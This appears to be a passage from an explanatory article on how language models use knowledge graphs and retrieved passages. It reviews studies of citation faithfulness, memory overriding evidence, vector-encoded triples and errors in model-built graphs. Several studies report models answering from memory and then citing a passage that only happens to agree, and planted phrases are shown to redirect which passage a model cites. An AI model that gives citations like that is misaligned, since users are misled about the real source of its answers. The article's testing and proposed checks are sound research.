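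For GPT-4.1-mini, the second prompt corrected 49 answers but made 21 correct ones wrong. The gains were largest for claims about whether something has a given property at all. The model didn't improve on claims that require several steps, perhaps because the links it needed were more than one step away. It judged 94 per cent of the refuted claims correctly, but only 70 per cent of the supported ones. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that absence is easier to detect than presence. That would be a problem outside the test, because a model that treats a missing triple as a refutation will reject many true claims that nobody has entered in the graph.

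The 100 questions from Langlais and colleagues test a model's ability to search more than its judgment. Half name their subject, while the rest replace names with descriptions, so "the Circuit de Monaco" might become a street circuit for motor racing. A program checked that each of these reworded questions still had exactly one answer in the graph and that each condition was necessary when it was added. The models called the 13 functions either directly or from Python code, and using Python kept most of the results out of the prompt.

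| Model | Use of the functions | Named, of 50 | Described, of 50 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Direct | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| gpt-6-luna | Through code | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Direct | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Through code | 46 | 28 | 74 |

Langlais and colleagues attribute the gain to better handling of the results, but the models also searched far more. On the harder questions, gpt-6-luna made 13 graph calls per question when it called the functions directly and 15,575 when it used code. It reached the right item in 35 of the 50 runs with code, compared with 17 without. In both cases, it answered correctly in only about half of the runs that reached the right item.

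Nobody will read a complete log of 15,575 calls. To make the answer traceable in practice, the software would have to pick out the few statements that the answer depends on. The models in the test were also told that every question had an answer, so the test can't show whether they would report that the graph has none.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

Retrieval largely prevents models from citing invented references, because software can reject a citation to any source the system didn't retrieve. But a model can still answer from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and as faithful only if the passage also influenced the model to produce that statement.

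A reader cannot tell the two cases apart, so researchers alter the evidence and ask the model again. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a Cohere model, and added them to passages that the model had not cited for those phrases. The model then cited 57 per cent of the altered passages that were relevant but previously uncited, and 12 per cent of the random ones. The paper's summary wrongly describes the 57 per cent as a share of the model's citations.

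Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a model with seven billion weights and added a control without the planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

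Planted phrases led the model to cite the passage containing them in 9 to 15 per cent of cases on questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 per cent on questions based on web pages. The control also showed that one of the original variants is misleading, because it plants the phrase in a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. That passage counts as cited even without the phrase. Three search agents that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers were no more faithful than the model they were trained from.

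Experiments inside a model suggest why a few matching words are enough for it to cite a document. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped internal vectors between runs of Llama 3.1 8B with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The vector at the answer itself was not among the most decisive, so the model may produce the answer and the citation by partly separate processes.

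Planted phrases show how easily a citation moves, but not where the answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests the source of the answer more directly by changing a number, usually a year, everywhere it appears in the retrieved passages. A model that gives the changed number has used the passages, and one that gives the original has answered from memory.

Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the classifiable claims came from memory. In the four largest models, between 89 and 100 per cent of those claims had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The share of claims from memory depends on how implausible the altered year is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 per cent when the year moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 per cent when it moved by 120 to 200.

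In an earlier version of the test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so the original year still appeared in titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The unchanged titles roughly doubled the measured rates. In the corrected test, about a quarter of the answers from the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the altered year and the one it had learned, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Such answers are more useful to a reader than either year alone.

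Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect answers from memory with a standard program that checks whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But the cited passages in their test contained the changed year, so comparing the two years would have revealed the mismatch. The result therefore mostly shows that this kind of checker handles numbers poorly. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, and then even a perfect comparison can't show which one produced the answer.

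All these tests used text passages. The comparison is easier with a graph, because a program can check whether the identifier in the answer matches the one the query returned. If the graph returns Krause and the model answers "Reiter", the program can block the answer. If both are Krause, the citation supports the answer, and a reader who opens the source can rely on it however the model arrived at the name. Faithfulness matters more when someone corrects the graph, because a model that answered from memory may not change its answer.

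### When memory and evidence disagree

Dell'Oro tested this by changing the right answers wherever they appeared in the graphs. With three sets of readable changes, from slight to comical, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano gave the altered answer in 39 to 64 per cent of cases and the original in 8 to 31 per cent; the remaining answers matched neither. In almost every setting, at least 60 per cent of the errors occurred even though the prompt contained a correct path, so better searching alone would not have prevented them.

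A fourth version replaced most answers with meaningless strings of characters. The original names no longer appeared in the graph, yet GPT-4.1 still produced them in 57 per cent of cases with Reasoning on Graphs and in 17 per cent with Graph Constrained Reasoning. These answers must have come from the model's weights. A model can sensibly ignore an absurd entry, but if it then cites the graph for its answer, the citation is false. GPT-4.1 answered only 86 of the questions, so its percentages are rough.

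Models also keep wrong answers when the evidence is accurate. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025. Each model first judged each claim several times without evidence, and was counted as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. Accurate evidence then corrected only about 25 to 44 per cent of the confident errors.

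The same models often changed correct verdicts when given false evidence. DeepSeek-V3 kept 72 per cent of its confident correct verdicts and Llama 3 8B only 30 per cent. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by making a model rely more on the evidence, because errors in the graph would then do more harm.

Some questions require a model to combine facts from the graph with facts from its own memory. Suppose the prompt contains only the triple that Krause governs Munich, and the user asks which river flows through the city he governs. The model has to supply the Isar from memory. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that models often fail to do this, even with facts they had just stated correctly. On one set of biology questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 36 per cent of the time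 with no extra information and 60 per cent of the time when given half the information it needed. When a model does combine the two sources, a good system would cite the graph for the fact that Krause governs Munich and mark the river as coming from the model.

These studies do not cover the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently. Anyone who runs a graph system can repeat the basic test without access to the weights. They can replace Krause with an invented name in a test copy of the graph and ask for the mayor again. If the answer is still "Krause", it didn't come from the graph.

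### Triples as vectors inside the model

Another approach avoids both queries and long prompts by turning the triples into vectors that the model can use directly. KBLaM, a design from Microsoft researchers, splits the statement about Munich into a key for "head of government of Munich" and a value for "Dominik Krause". A text encoder and a small trained adapter convert each into a vector that fits the model's attention layers. For a query vector q that the model computes from the question, leaving out constants and the words of the prompt, attention adds

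output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

The weights aᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the keys that best match the question. If the statement about Munich gets a weight of 0.9 and one about Nuremberg gets 0.1, the model receives a mixture of the two mayors' vectors that is mostly Krause's.

This resembles the feed-forward memories described earlier, but each pair comes from a known triple. When the mayor changes, a developer can replace one pair without retraining the model. The triples take up no space in the prompt, and the computation needed to attend to them grows only in proportion to their number. AtlasKV extends this to much larger graphs by arranging the keys in a hierarchy, so the model doesn't have to compare the question with every key.

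However, people can't read the vectors. Gao and colleagues don't count them as explicit knowledge, because a person can't directly inspect, cite or revise them, even if a program can regenerate them from readable triples. A developer can keep a list of the original triples and record which keys received the most weight. This gives the reader a likely source, but the model may still have produced the answer from its ordinary weights.

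The vectors are also hard to reuse, because a different model generally needs a new adapter and new vectors. But any program can use the identifier Q1726, and two organisations can use it to join their data. The basic key-value pair also has no place for a rank, a start date or a reference, so those have to stay in the original graph.

### Graphs that models build from documents

Many organisations have documents but no graph, and a language model can build one by extracting triples from the documents. Each triple can then be linked to the text it came from, unlike in a graph extracted from a model's weights. Gao and colleagues describe the ATLAS graphs, which a system called AutoSchemaKG built from more than 50 million documents. The graphs have over 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion links. The system writes relations as free phrases and works out a schema afterwards.

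A triple can cite a genuine source and still misrepresent it. Suppose an article says that Krause, formerly Reiter's deputy, became mayor in May. A model might extract "Dieter Reiter, deputy of, Dominik Krause". The link to the article works, the article is reliable and both names appear in it, but the triple has the relation backwards. A model could also get the direction right, with "Dominik Krause, deputy of, Dieter Reiter", but leave out that this was in the past.

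These errors are hard to notice. Both triples would pass a check for dead links, and they would also pass a type check, since both ends of the relation are people. If 1 per cent of the links in the ATLAS graphs misrepresented their documents, there would be 59 million such errors. A model that answers from the graph could repeat one of them and cite a real article for it.

Extraction errors are easier to find if the graph stores the exact sentence behind each triple, along with the model and version that extracted it. A reader can then check the triple against one sentence instead of searching a whole article. If one version is found to often reverse "deputy of", a query can list every triple it extracted with that relation.
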